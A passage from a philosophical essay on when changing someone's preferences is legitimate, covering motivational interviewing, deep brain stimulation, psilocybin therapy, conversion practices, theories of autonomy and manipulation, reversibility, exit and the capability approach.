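The founders' rules for motivational interviewing are mostly about whose interests the counsellor serves. Miller and Rollnick think it unethical to use the method to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or persuade people to join a research project. When a diamond company advertised for a motivational interviewer to increase its sales, they answered in *Non-Ethical Practice of MI* that nobody should ever use the method to benefit the provider. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (2025) raises the same worry about software, warning that malicious actors could have chatbots do the interviewing.

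Miller also asks counsellors to decide consciously whether to steer a client. If a client is wondering whether to have children, he says, the counsellor should stay out of it. If a client injects heroin mixed with methamphetamine, the counsellor should steer. For cases in between, he borrows a test from a colleague, Terri Moyers, who asks whether a waitress who spends ten hours a day on her feet, and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, would be content for the counsellor to have no opinion. This is a sensible check on a counsellor who is too timid to discourage drunk driving, but it is a poor guide to a client's rights, because the waitress may also have firm views about whether other people should have children. The test also fits poorly with the 2009 rule that the change should be in the client's interest and not someone else's, since one of Miller's reasons for steering the drunk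 driver is that he endangers other people.

Black and Forsberg think that good intentions and respect for the client's choices are not enough to settle which goals a counsellor may encourage. A bookmaker could claim to respect a thrill-seeker's wishes while encouraging him to bet. A cancer doctor who sincerely wants the best for a patient might steer her towards another round of chemotherapy that she has good reason to refuse. They conclude that someone has to judge each goal on its merits, and that this should not be left to the individual counsellor. They still think the method is probably acceptable for encouraging people to take medicine that prevents HIV, for example, because the benefit is large enough to justify some risk of manipulation.

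Staying neutral is also difficult. Miller's tool for it is the decisional balance, in which the counsellor gives equal attention to the reasons on both sides. But he later reported that this exercise tends to lower ambivalent people's commitment to change. A woman who is unsure about having a child may therefore leave a neutral session a little more likely to go on as she is, and if she does so for long enough, she will not have one.

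Counsellors can at least tell clients whether they are staying neutral or hoping for a particular change. The UNC School of Medicine (2025) repeats the founders' advice to tell clients when the counsellor intends to stay neutral. Counsellors could just as easily tell the drinker that they hope she will cut down and will be listening for her reasons to. If the method stopped working once she knew that, it would be hard to claim that it only draws out what she already wants.

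### The man who came to love Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a patient, Mr B., whose musical taste no counsellor had tried to change. He was 59 and had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons in Amsterdam implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain involved in reward, and connected them to battery-powered stimulators under his collarbones. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He felt confident and calm, and started to call himself "Mr. B. II".

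For decades he had mildly liked the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and Dutch songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years listened to almost nothing else, without tiring of it as people usually do. But whenever the stimulators ran down or accidentally went off, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites, apparently without noticing the switch.

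Mantione and colleagues take this as a sign that the stimulation directly caused the new taste. They reject the idea that he had merely swapped one obsession for another, because he enjoyed the music and wasn't anxious without it. They also suggest that Cash suited his new self-confidence, since he imagined himself as the hero of a film when he listened. This is a single case, and nobody switched the device off without his knowledge to see what he would play, but both of their explanations make his taste depend on the stimulation.

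Mr B. had consented to treatment for his disorder, but not to acquiring a taste for Johnny Cash, which nobody could have warned him about. This does not seem to wrong him, because his doctors weren't trying to change his taste in music and the new one harmed nobody. The change is also about as reversible as a preference could be, although switching off the stimulation usually brings back the symptoms of the disorder. Mr B. would endorse his new taste with the stimulation on and his old one with it off, and it isn't obvious which judgment should count.

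If a treatment changed a patient's wants more seriously, doctors would have to decide whether to ask the patient with or without its effects. Albert Leentjens and colleagues described such a case in 2004. Deep brain stimulation had relieved a Dutch patient's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and drugs did not control the mania. With the device off, he could think clearly but was bedridden. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They were right to ask him then, because the stimulation could not have produced his approval of it.

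### Agreeing to a change of outlook

The effects of psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, can't be stopped at will once a patient has taken it. In trials, patients usually take one or two large doses under supervision, with talking therapy before and after. In 2025, the company Compass Pathways reported that in a trial with 258 people, one dose reduced depression scores on a 60-point scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo after six weeks.

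Psychedelic therapy may also change how people see the world. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues found that healthy volunteers who had a mystical experience on psilocybin scored higher on openness, a trait that covers curiosity and imagination, and still did more than a year later. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed 866 people before they attended psychedelic ceremonies and followed them for up to six months. On average, those who replied had moved away from the view that only physical things exist. A randomised trial in depressed patients found a similar shift after psilocybin but not after an ordinary antidepressant. But a later survey by Sandeep Nayak and colleagues found that people who took psilocybin did not switch between atheism and belief. People who choose to attend a ceremony may be looking for a new outlook, so the trial is better evidence than the surveys,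 though it was small.

In the clinic, this raises Paul's problem about transformative experience. If a patient can't know what the experience is like or what she will believe afterwards, it isn't clear what she is agreeing to. William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that doctors should therefore use an enhanced form of consent and tell patients that their personality and values may change. Daniel Villiger replied in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (2024) that patients often know enough, because they know that they want to escape their present condition and that the treatment offers an effective way to do it.

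Villiger's argument works well for a patient who has been miserable for twenty years and has tried everything else, but less well for changes unrelated to her misery. She can want to stop being depressed without wanting to give up her view of the universe, so she needs the warning that Smith and Sisti recommend.

Consent also can't protect her much once the drug takes hold, because she can't leave the experience for about six hours, so she has to settle beforehand what she agrees to. A small study by Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues found that LSD, a related drug, made ten volunteers more suggestible. A therapist's values might therefore affect her more than they would in an ordinary session. Matthew Johnson, a psychologist who has run psilocybin trials, warned in 2021 against therapists bringing their own spiritual beliefs into sessions, even by displaying a statue of the Buddha. Mason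 Marks and colleagues proposed in 2024 that consent should cover suggestibility and whether the therapist may touch the patient.

### When a client asks to be straight

Conversion practices try to change a person's sexual orientation, or to stop someone being transgender. They have included prayer, talking therapy and electric shocks. In 1972 Charles Moan and Robert Heath, in New Orleans, reported stimulating a gay man's brain to try to give him heterosexual desires. The area they stimulated was close to the one that surgeons later chose for Mr B.

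A task force of the American Psychological Association reviewed 83 studies in 2009 and concluded that attempts to change sexual orientation were unlikely to succeed and carried some risk of harm. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer had published interviews in 2003 with 200 people who said therapy had made them more heterosexual. He apologised in 2012 because he could not tell whether their accounts were true. His study is another example of how little patients' later approval can prove, particularly when they have paid for a change and their church is hoping for it.

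The best-known evidence that therapy to change sexual orientation does harm comes from surveys. John Blosnich and colleagues (2020) studied 1,518 gay, lesbian and bisexual adults in the United States, about 7 per cent of whom had undergone attempts to change their orientation. That group had nearly twice the odds of having thought about suicide as the others, even after the researchers allowed for abuse and other troubles in childhood. The sociologist Paul Sullins objected that some of them had been suicidal before the therapy, which may have been why they went. This is a fair point about what surveys can prove, but there is still no good evidence that the therapy works.

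Some gay clients ask for therapy to change their sexual orientation. The psychologist Mark Yarhouse argued in 1998 that therapists should respect such a request as the client's own choice, especially if it comes from his religion. Professional bodies mostly reject this argument. They say that homosexuality is not an illness that needs a cure, and that the wish to be rid of it often comes from other people's contempt. A man who fears dogs would want to lose his fear even if nobody else minded it, whereas many gay clients would have no reason to change if their families accepted them.

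This doesn't fit every client, since a devout man may sincerely believe that his desires are wrong. The American Psychological Association's task force advised therapists to help such a person explore how he wants to live, without deciding the outcome in advance. If he chose celibacy, for example, his therapist would be helping him act on his values without promising him new desires.

Brian Earp, Anders Sandberg and Julian Savulescu pointed out in 2014 that drugs might one day change whom people are attracted to. If that happened, therapists could no longer refuse a client's request on the ground that no treatment works. They would have to rely on the argument about contempt, which is harder to apply because it means doubting what a client says he wants.

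Professional bodies agree less about gender identity. In 2024, the UK Council for Psychotherapy withdrew from a joint British statement against conversion practices because of concerns about how it applied to children. The council wanted to protect therapists who explore a child's distress about gender without aiming at any particular result.

### Agreeing on a goal, and stopping

The psychologist Edward Bordin described the working relationship in therapy as a bond between therapist and patient, along with agreement on goals and the tasks that will achieve them. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993) note that patients who form a good relationship early tend to do better. An agreed goal also lets a patient object to a change she didn't ask for. Elsa couldn't do that because the cult never told her what it was trying to achieve.

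Agreement isn't enough, since a gay client and a conversion therapist may agree completely. Unlike an advertiser, a therapist also has a duty of care, which can require her to refuse a client's request, as a surgeon may refuse to amputate a healthy leg. This duty protects clients only if the profession is right about what harms them, but American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a disorder until 1973.

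Most therapy also ends, which lets patients see whether their new wants last without it. When the woman who drank too much stops seeing her counsellor, she goes back to friends who drink and no longer has someone helping her state her reasons for drinking less. If she still wants to drink less a year later, her wish no longer depends on the person who encouraged it. Mr B. can't check this without switching off his treatment, and a cult tries to stop its members from ever checking.

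## Do consent, later approval and honesty make the change legitimate?

Most therapists get their patients' consent, tell them honestly what a treatment is for, and can ask them afterwards whether they are glad of it. Each of these seems to make a change of preference more acceptable, but none seems to determine whether it is legitimate. Conversion therapy seems wrong even when the patient agrees to it and thanks the therapist, and Ruth's father did nothing wrong by teaching her to share, though she hadn't agreed to it.

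### Agreeing beforehand

Consent matters because people care about how they come to want things as well as about what they want. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reserves "meta-preference" for a person's views about which preferences to have, and calls her views about how they may form "preference-change preferences". A woman might be happy to end up loving jazz and still refuse to get there by hypnosis. If other people need her consent first, she can act on both views.

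A person can agree to the method, the aim or the result of a change in her tastes. Daniel agreed to the method, because he chose to listen, and to the aim, because he wanted to hear what his friend heard. Elsa agreed only to join a group. Nobody asked her about the drugs or told her that the cult meant to make her love jazz. Requiring consent therefore gives the right answer in both cases, as long as joining the group doesn't count as consenting to the change.

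Nobody can agree to the result in quite the same way. Daniel didn't know what loving jazz would be like, just as Callard's music student only partly grasps what she is after. If people had to appreciate a new taste fully before consenting to it, nobody could consent to music lessons. A more reasonable requirement is that they know the method and the aim, and can reconsider as they learn more.

Even this version of the consent requirement is too strict for much of ordinary life. A man who marries a keen hill walker may come to love hills without anyone asking for his consent, and his wife has not wronged him. Parents who sing lullabies may also shape a baby's tastes without wronging the baby, who can't consent.

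Consent is also too lenient a test. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses a case invented by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. She had agreed to the method and the aim, and knew more than most people could about the result. Mele says that she does not govern herself with respect to the craving, since she would drop it if she could. If a doctor had supplied the heroin, her written consent would be a weak defence.

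People can also consent for bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes a case from a 1986 book on informed consent, in which a patient agrees to take a drug only because her doctor has made clear that refusing would upset him. Anyone relying on consent therefore also has to show that it wasn't obtained by manipulation.

Sound consent can justify some strange methods. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) argues that for any process a critic says destroys self-government, we can imagine someone who freely wants her choices to come about that way. A man who pays a hypnotist to make him enjoy exercise has chosen that end himself, and it is hard to see why he should be less free than someone who joins a running club.

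### Wanting to want it

Later approval is weak evidence if it only means being content, as Mary was with her health plan. In 1971 Harry Frankfurt set out a more demanding kind, in which people want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His unwilling addict wants not to be moved by his craving. His willing addict is glad of his craving, and *Frankfurt's Theory* explains that he would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

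Asking whether someone wants to have a desire is a better test than asking whether he is enjoying himself. A man may love gambling and wish he didn't, or notice racist reactions in himself that he wants to be rid of. Frankfurt's account explains why such desires feel alien to the person who has them. Daniel, by contrast, wants his love of jazz to send him to concerts.

But a brainwasher can create the approval along with the desire. Cyr describes the usual objection, in which a man commits a terrible crime after someone has recently brainwashed him into thinking it is the right thing to do. He wanted to do it and wanted to be moved by that desire, so he meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet he doesn't seem free. Similarly, the cult can give Elsa both a love of jazz and a wish to go on loving it. The more thorough the cult's manipulation, the better it does on the test. Requiring all her desires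 to fit together doesn't help, because, as Christman points out, manipulators can shape a whole life coherently.

Frankfurt seems to accept this consequence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on views like his, it makes no difference where a person's attitudes came from. This is easier to accept given that he was asking whether a person acts freely, not whether other people treated her properly. Elsa's love of jazz could be fully her own by now, and the cult could still have wronged her by the way it produced that love.

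### Would she have resisted?

Christman's repair was to look back at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions, which amount to the following:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
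3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

Daniel passes easily. Elsa may not have resisted, but that doesn't count, because the drugs and the cult's techniques made it hard for her to reflect. Finley never paid attention to the process, so we have to guess how Finley would have reacted. Perhaps Finley would have welcomed the first few jazz videos and resisted the ones that arrived at two in the morning. In that case the interest in jazz is acceptable and the compulsion isn't, which seems sensible.

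The test gives a worse answer about Ruth, who did resist. She wanted to keep her sweets and knew that her father was trying to change that. Christman could say that a six-year-old can't reflect in the way he requires, but then his test doesn't apply to her, and her father needs another justification.

It can also be hard to know what an adult would have done. In later work, Christman changed the question to whether she would feel alienated from the desire if she reflected on it at length, knowing how she had acquired it. According to a review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this means feeling constrained by the desire and decidedly wanting to repudiate it. The reviewer thinks that requiring only hypothetical reflection is too weak a test of autonomy. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman raises the opposite worry, that requiring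 reflection seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

### Two philosophers with the same character

Mele's best-known example, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, is a harder case for the later version. Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it for twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values without her knowledge. Afterwards Beth works as hard as Ann and is just as happy about it.

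Ann and Beth now have the same values and would give the same answers if asked whether they approved of those values, so a test that examines only their present minds must treat them alike. Christman's original test can tell them apart, because Beth would presumably have resisted the brainwashers if she had known about them. Weimer argues that Christman's later test has trouble doing so, because Beth would judge the brainwashing by the values it gave her. She might well be shocked at first, but then grateful for the extra books she has written.

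Some philosophers reply that brainwashing must damage something in the victim, such as her ability to question her own values. Many real cults probably do cause such damage, but Weimer points out that Beth's brainwashers need not. They could leave her ability to reflect intact and make the new values so central to her that she judges everything else by them.

Mele concludes that how a person acquired a value matters. He holds that she is compelled to have it if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacity to control her mental life, and as a result is practically unable to shed it. That capacity includes the ability to assess and revise her values. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so the man who pays the hypnotist is not compelled. Ann could assess the arguments and books her teachers gave her, but the dean's brainwashers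 gave Beth nothing to assess.

Mele offers this as a sufficient condition for compulsion, and someone can wrong a person in ways it doesn't cover. If Elsa could shake off her love of jazz within a month of leaving the cult, the condition would not apply to her, but the cult would still have wronged her by drugging her.

Other philosophers, called incompatibilists, would say that neither Ann nor Beth governs herself if causes beyond her control fully explain what she does. On this view, everyone whose desires have such causes lacks self-government, and mind control only makes this easier to see. Incompatibilists may be right about free will, but their argument doesn't help us judge the people who influenced Ann and Beth, and whoever taught Ann philosophy still behaved better than the dean.

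### What counts as manipulation?

The dean could not have carried out his plan openly, which suggests a third test, that people who change someone's preferences must not lie to her or hide what they are doing. This test gives the right answer about Beth and Elsa, and about advertisements that associated cigarettes with the vigour of a cowboy. Philosophers disagree about what honesty requires beyond not telling lies, and theories of manipulation are mostly attempts to answer that question.

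The theory that manipulators bypass a person's reason counts either too little or too much as manipulation, depending on what "bypass" means. If it means leaving reason out altogether, hardly any real influence qualifies. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine, but a man who nags his wife into giving up her friends would not count as a manipulator. If it means any influence other than argument, then showing people frightening pictures of diseased lungs and wearing a suit to an interview are both manipulative.

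Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) say instead that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that a person isn't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of. This definition explains what is troubling about a company that uses the mere exposure effect on its customers. It doesn't fit nagging, guilt trips or pressure from friends, which the victim usually notices.

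Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone fall short of ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. The result might be a false belief, guilt about something that wasn't her fault, or too much attention to something that hardly matters. Anne Barnhill (2014) adds that falling short in these ways is typically not in the victim's interest. Their accounts help to distinguish a music teacher from a casino. A teacher who points out how Schubert delays a note helps students notice something worth hearing, while a casino that plays a fanfare for every small win distracts gamblers from their losses.

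Defenders of the trickery theory disagree about whose ideals count. Suppose the members of Elsa's cult sincerely believe that jazz is sacred and that everyone should worship it. If manipulators have to think they are inducing a mistake, as Noggle proposed, these members aren't manipulating her, whatever methods they use. If it only has to be a real mistake, we must decide whether worshipping jazz is a mistake before we can judge what they did. The honesty test then depends partly on the resulting preference, although it was supposed to depend only on the process.

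In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk argues that the trickery theory fails in the cases that matter most. He thinks manipulators are careless, choosing a method because it works without caring whether it shows the other person any reason to do or feel what they want. This fits the company behind Finley's feed, which needn't want to deceive anyone. It would also apply to a teacher who wanted her pupils to love poetry and didn't mind how. But it might wrongly condemn a tired parent who will try anything to get a child to eat.

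In 2005 Alan Strudler described influence that works only because the person doesn't know how it works. This suggests a practical version of the honesty test, asking whether the influence would still work if its target knew about it. A mother could explain the lullaby to her child years later and it would still be a comfort. A motivational interviewer can tell a drinker that she hopes he will cut down, and the interview can still work. The dean's plan would have failed if he had explained it to Beth, because she would have called a lawyer.

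Openness alone doesn't make a process acceptable, since a cult could announce that it shuns members who dislike jazz, and then do it. According to Noggle's more recent theory (2025), such pressure resembles trickery because both work by inducing mistakes. He argues that trickery makes people adopt a faulty belief or feeling, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgment. But some people who give in to pressure may not be making a mistake. If Elsa has no friends outside the cult, pretending to like jazz may be her best option.

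### Is manipulation always wrong?

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later improves her career options and her ability to examine her own life. It is hard to say that he has reduced her autonomy overall. Many philosophers would still say he should have persuaded her honestly if he could, but that the benefits outweigh the wrong. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that in some situations the presumption doesn't hold, and in others something more important outweighs it.

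Sarah Buss (2005) goes further, arguing that manipulation doesn't take away its victims' autonomy, because they still make their own choices, and that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all of it. People who are falling in love, for example, conceal their faults and play hard to get. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because it smooths over a lot of awkwardness. They are probably right about flirting and tact. But couples normally find out about each other's faults and can respond to them, while Beth might never learn what the dean did.

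Sophie Gibert (2023) argues that manipulation is not a special kind of wrong, and that when it is wrong, this is because it infringes some other right. Someone who agrees with her can still condemn the dean, but only for interfering with Beth's mind without her permission, so the objection depends on consent.

### Learning where a taste came from

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, proposed a related test for political power. A state can't justify itself by its citizens' acceptance if its own coercive power made them accept it. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes the danger as acceptance that is merely "an artefact of power". Aytac's *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (2022) quotes a broader version from Williams's 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*. In that version, if someone discovers that she accepts a moral claim only because somebody's power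 made her accept it, she has no reason to go on accepting it.

Williams was writing about beliefs, which can be unfounded in a way that a liking for coffee can't. For tastes, it seems better to ask whether the person would still want the taste once she knew how she got it. The answer differs for a craving created by advertising, a love of poetry and a liking for vegetables.

Suppose a man craves one brand of cola because its advertisements always showed it at parties. He then learns that the company chose the parties to make lonely people want the drink. If he believed that the cola made an evening livelier, he has lost his only reason to believe it. He may also find that he can't pick out the brand in a blind tasting, and feel foolish for paying extra. He will probably still like the taste of cola, and nothing he has learned gives him a reason not to, but he may lose his attachment to the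 brand. Some philosophers argue that critics greatly exaggerate the power of advertising, so the advertisements may have had little to do with either preference.

Suppose a boy of fifteen starts reading poetry because he admires his teacher and wants her to think well of him. At thirty he realises this. If pleasing her were still the only thing he got out of poems, he would have no reason to go on reading them. But by now he probably reads them for what he notices in the lines, so the discovery makes little difference. Williams's word "sole" matters here because it allows for values that begin for a poor reason and later gain better ones. The boy's love of poetry could pass the test even if the teacher had tricked him into her class by telling him it was easy. He would be right to keep reading and to think that she shouldn't have lied.

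The vegetable case is simpler. If a girl who ate red pepper for stickers at five learns at fifteen that her parents were trying to make her like it, she probably won't mind. They hid very little, since she knew what the stickers were for. The stickers may not have caused the liking, because children who got no reward in the trial by Cooke and colleagues also came to like their vegetable more. She also has good reasons to want the taste, such as her health.

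The test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's. Robert Young (1980) proposed a similar test, based on whether a person still identifies with a desire after learning what produced it. Christman objects that sufficiently fierce conditioning could make her identify with it even then. Elsa might learn everything about the drugs and still conclude that the cult had done her a kindness, because she would never have listened to jazz otherwise.

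Williams's test can also rule out too much. Aytac argues that some people accept a state because its power over others has become part of their own social identity. Their acceptance fails the test because the state's power produced it, but Aytac doesn't think the state has dominated them, since it never used that power on them. Tastes can fail the test unfairly too. The surgeon's daughter took up the cello because her parents thought it refined, and she came to love playing. If she realised why she had started, she might be embarrassed enough to sell the cello.

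Both problems get smaller if the person has some distance from whoever influenced her. Elsa's answer would count for more after a year away from the cult, with other friends and some knowledge of what its critics say. The cellist should probably wait a few months before selling.

### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence?

None of these tests is both necessary and sufficient, though some philosophers would disagree with the answers in the table.

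| Test | Must a legitimate change pass it? | Is passing it enough? | Who would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent to the method and aim | Yes, if someone uses an intrusive method on an adult; otherwise no | No | Christman allows that a person can freely want any process at all |
| Later approval | No | No | Frankfurt thinks that endorsing a desire is what matters, whatever its origin |
| Honesty | Usually | No | Buss and Cohen think much manipulation is harmless |
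| Surviving the truth about its origin | No | No | Williams thinks a moral claim that rests solely on power has lost its support |

Later approval isn't necessary for a change to be legitimate, because people can regret changes that nobody brought about wrongly. A woman might learn chess from an honest teacher, play for twenty years and wish she had spent them on something else. Her regret doesn't show that the teacher wronged her, but if most of his former pupils felt the same way, that would be a reason to ask what he had told them. Likewise, approval is some evidence that a change was legitimate when the person has had a real chance to withhold it.

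Honesty comes closest to being necessary, because a hidden method is usually one the person would object to. The exceptions are mostly cases where she can easily find out the truth or would be amused to learn it. Consent has wider exceptions, since children can't give it and people don't ask for it before introducing a friend to a new band. But it seems indispensable for brain stimulation or a large dose of psilocybin.

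Consent, later approval and honesty together are still not enough to make the change legitimate. Suppose a doctor tells Alice the truth about heroin, including exactly how the craving will form, and gives it to her at her request. This time she becomes Frankfurt's willing addict, who never regrets her addiction and would act to restore the craving if it faded. Many people would still think the doctor had done something wrong, if only because Alice could not stop if she changed her mind.

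## Must the change be reversible or widen what a person can do?

Alice's doctor told her the truth and had her consent, but once the craving had formed she couldn't stop. A person in her position may lack any of three abilities: to undo the change and get her old preferences back, to stop the change partway, or to leave the people or product causing it. Exit covers stopping and leaving, but not undoing.

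Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A woman who takes violin lessons can stop or change teachers whenever she likes, but she will probably always notice flat notes afterwards. A member of Elsa's cult might be able to skip the jazz sessions but would lose all her friends if she left.

### Steering a change while it happens

Ammann judges the legitimacy of a change by how far the person directs it and can slow, halt or redirect it, so her account is mainly about stopping a change partway. She calls the account provisional and wants to test it on parenting and education. It will run into trouble there, because Ruth did not start her father's lessons in sharing and could not have halted them.

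People can also lose the ability to steer when nobody is stopping them. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's worry about people adopting simple measures of what they value. Suppose a student goes to university because she is curious about history, then starts to focus on her grade average. She pays attention to whatever earns grades. Curiosity doesn't, so she may not notice that she is losing it. She is free to change course but no longer comes across reasons to. Ammann accepts that grades are useful for comparing students, but she argues that people correct their values by noticing things those values leave out.

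One objection to Ammann's account is that some changes are worthless or harmful unless the person completes them. One reader compared them to a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. If someone would endorse such a change now, and would still endorse it later when she knew more, it seems acceptable even though she couldn't reverse it. Ammann had some sympathy for this objection, since people sometimes do better by committing themselves. But she replied that nobody knows what a better-informed version of a person would want, or whether there is only one such version. She accepts losing some good changes, as with the button for world peace, because she thinks that giving up her criterion would risk much worse ones.

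Unlike the bridge, most new tastes can be abandoned partway. A beginner who gives up the violin after a term has lost some money and some evenings, but is otherwise about where she started. A psilocybin session is more like the bridge, because the patient can't leave halfway. So is leaving a strict religious community, since a person may lose her old friends a year before she makes new ones. It seems reasonable to allow such a change if the person chooses it beforehand, knows roughly how long she will be unable to stop, and is free again afterwards. Alice could meet the first two conditions, but heroin would not leave her free afterwards.

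### Why undoing is the wrong test

A legitimate change need not be reversible. Teaching a child to read gives her an ability she can't switch off, and nobody thinks this wrongs her. In 1935 the American psychologist J. Ridley Stroop asked people to name the colour of the ink in which a word appeared, and they took much longer when the word named a different colour, because they couldn't help reading it.

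A first language is an even clearer case, because a baby can't refuse it or stop learning it halfway. Christophe Pallier and colleagues (2003) tested eight adults whom French families had adopted from Korea between the ages of three and eight. The adoptees recognised spoken Korean no better than French people who had never learned it. So a child can lose a first language, but these children lost Korean while French was replacing it. Nobody could have returned them to having no language, or would have had any reason to.

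Parenthood is a harder case because a parent who regrets it can neither get his old self back nor leave without hurting somebody else. This counts against requiring that people be able to leave at every stage, as well as against requiring reversibility. But people can usually stop before they have a child, and Callard observes that they approach parenthood gradually, by looking after other people's children. Relatives who press a woman into motherhood wrong her by taking away her chance to decide against it beforehand.

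Reversibility is also too lenient a test. Suppose a snack created a craving that vanished completely after a month without it, but hardly anybody lasted the month. The change would be fully reversible, yet most people who ate the snack would keep the craving. Nicotine is close to this case. Withdrawal symptoms mostly fade within about four weeks, but only 3 to 5 per cent of smokers who try to quit without help are still not smoking six to twelve months later. A pill that cured the craving would not fully solve the problem, since smokers would still have to be able to afford it and want to take it.

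Exit is the better test in both cases. A literate adult can give up books tomorrow, while the smoker can't easily give up cigarettes. But exit takes some judgment to apply, because people lose something when they leave almost anything. A woman who leaves a choir may lose friends too, because she no longer sees them on Thursdays. The cult's members drop anyone who leaves because the cult tells them to. That loss is meant to keep people in, which makes it a much better reason to object.

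It is also hard to tell from the people who stay whether they could leave, because somebody who loves her choir and somebody trapped in a cult both turn up every week. It is more useful to find out how many of those who tried to leave succeeded, what they lost by leaving, and whether they could make a living afterwards. That would be a fairer way to judge an Amish upbringing than the high proportion of children who choose to join.

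### Being able to do more

A change can make a person worse off even if they are free to leave. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach, which focuses on what people are able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines capabilities as the things people can do and be if they choose, such as getting an education, marrying or travelling.

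In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) explains why people who own the same things may have different capabilities. Two people can have identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, she may not be able to get about on hers. Similarly, before his weeks of listening, Daniel could have bought every jazz record his friend owned and got nothing out of them. Learning to hear the music added to what he could do, though the shops sold the same records as before.

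Capability also avoids a weakness of later approval. Sen describes a disabled man who has come to terms with his condition and takes pleasure in small mercies. He may be as contented as anyone, but he still can't move about freely. Likewise, whatever Elsa thinks of the cult, we can ask whether she can now enjoy an evening without jazz or keep a friend who finds it dull.

The test is what a person could do, whether or not she does it. In Sen's best-known example, a person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat more. A woman who plays nothing but jazz has lost very little if she could still enjoy pop whenever she wanted. But Mr B., who ignored his old favourites while his brain stimulators were on, may have lost the ability to enjoy them during that time.

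Widening what a person can do can't be enough to make a change legitimate, and Sen's own work shows why. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen imagines Natasha, who would choose to go out for the evening. If authoritarian guardians order her to go out, they violate what he calls the process aspect of her freedom, even though she would have gone out anyway. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Other people might have removed engineering from her options, pressed her to adopt a village chief's preferences, or chosen for her. Foster thinks such interference can change how we judge the outcome even if she ends up in the job she would have picked freely. Similarly, a cult that drugged Elsa into liking jazz would have wronged her even if she kept all her old tastes and so gained wider capabilities.

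### Pop, jazz or both

Suppose a listener enjoys only pop. A year later, she either enjoys both pop and jazz, or enjoys jazz and can no longer bear pop. She clearly seems to have gained something in the first case, but the second is harder to judge. Economists have tried to compare such sets of options formally.

One method is to rank sets of options by inclusion. One set offers more freedom than another if it contains everything in the other and something else. Pop and jazz together therefore offer more freedom than pop alone, but inclusion doesn't rank pop alone against jazz alone, because neither set contains the other.

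Another method is to count the options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anybody who accepts three plausible rules has to do this:

- **No choice.** All sets with only one option offer equal freedom.
- **Some choice.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

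Musical tastes can illustrate the proof. Pop alone and jazz alone offer equal freedom because each is a single option. Adding folk to both keeps them equal, so pop and folk offer as much freedom as jazz and folk. Folk alone also equals opera alone, and adding jazz to both shows that jazz and folk offer as much as jazz and opera. Pop and folk therefore offer as much freedom as jazz and opera, although the two sets have nothing in common. Similar steps show that any two sets of the same size are equal and that a larger set always offers more. On this view, a listener who swaps pop for jazz has neither gained nor lost freedom.

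Sen objects that the worth of the options matters. He finds it odd to say that someone choosing among a bad, an awful and a gruesome option is as free as someone choosing among a good, an excellent and a superb one. Foster traces the problem to the rule about having no choice. He shows that weakening the other two rules hardly helps, because the only new possibilities are to treat all sets as equal or to stop counting at some limit. He thinks counting options makes sense if we know nothing about them except that they differ, but usually we know more.

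We could instead judge each set by its best option, as standard economics does, but the result depends on which ratings we use. In Pettigrew's calculations, the listener who swapped pop for jazz lost by her old ratings and gained by her new ones. Foster describes a method for people who don't yet know which preferences they will have when they choose. By this method, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best under every preference the person might have.

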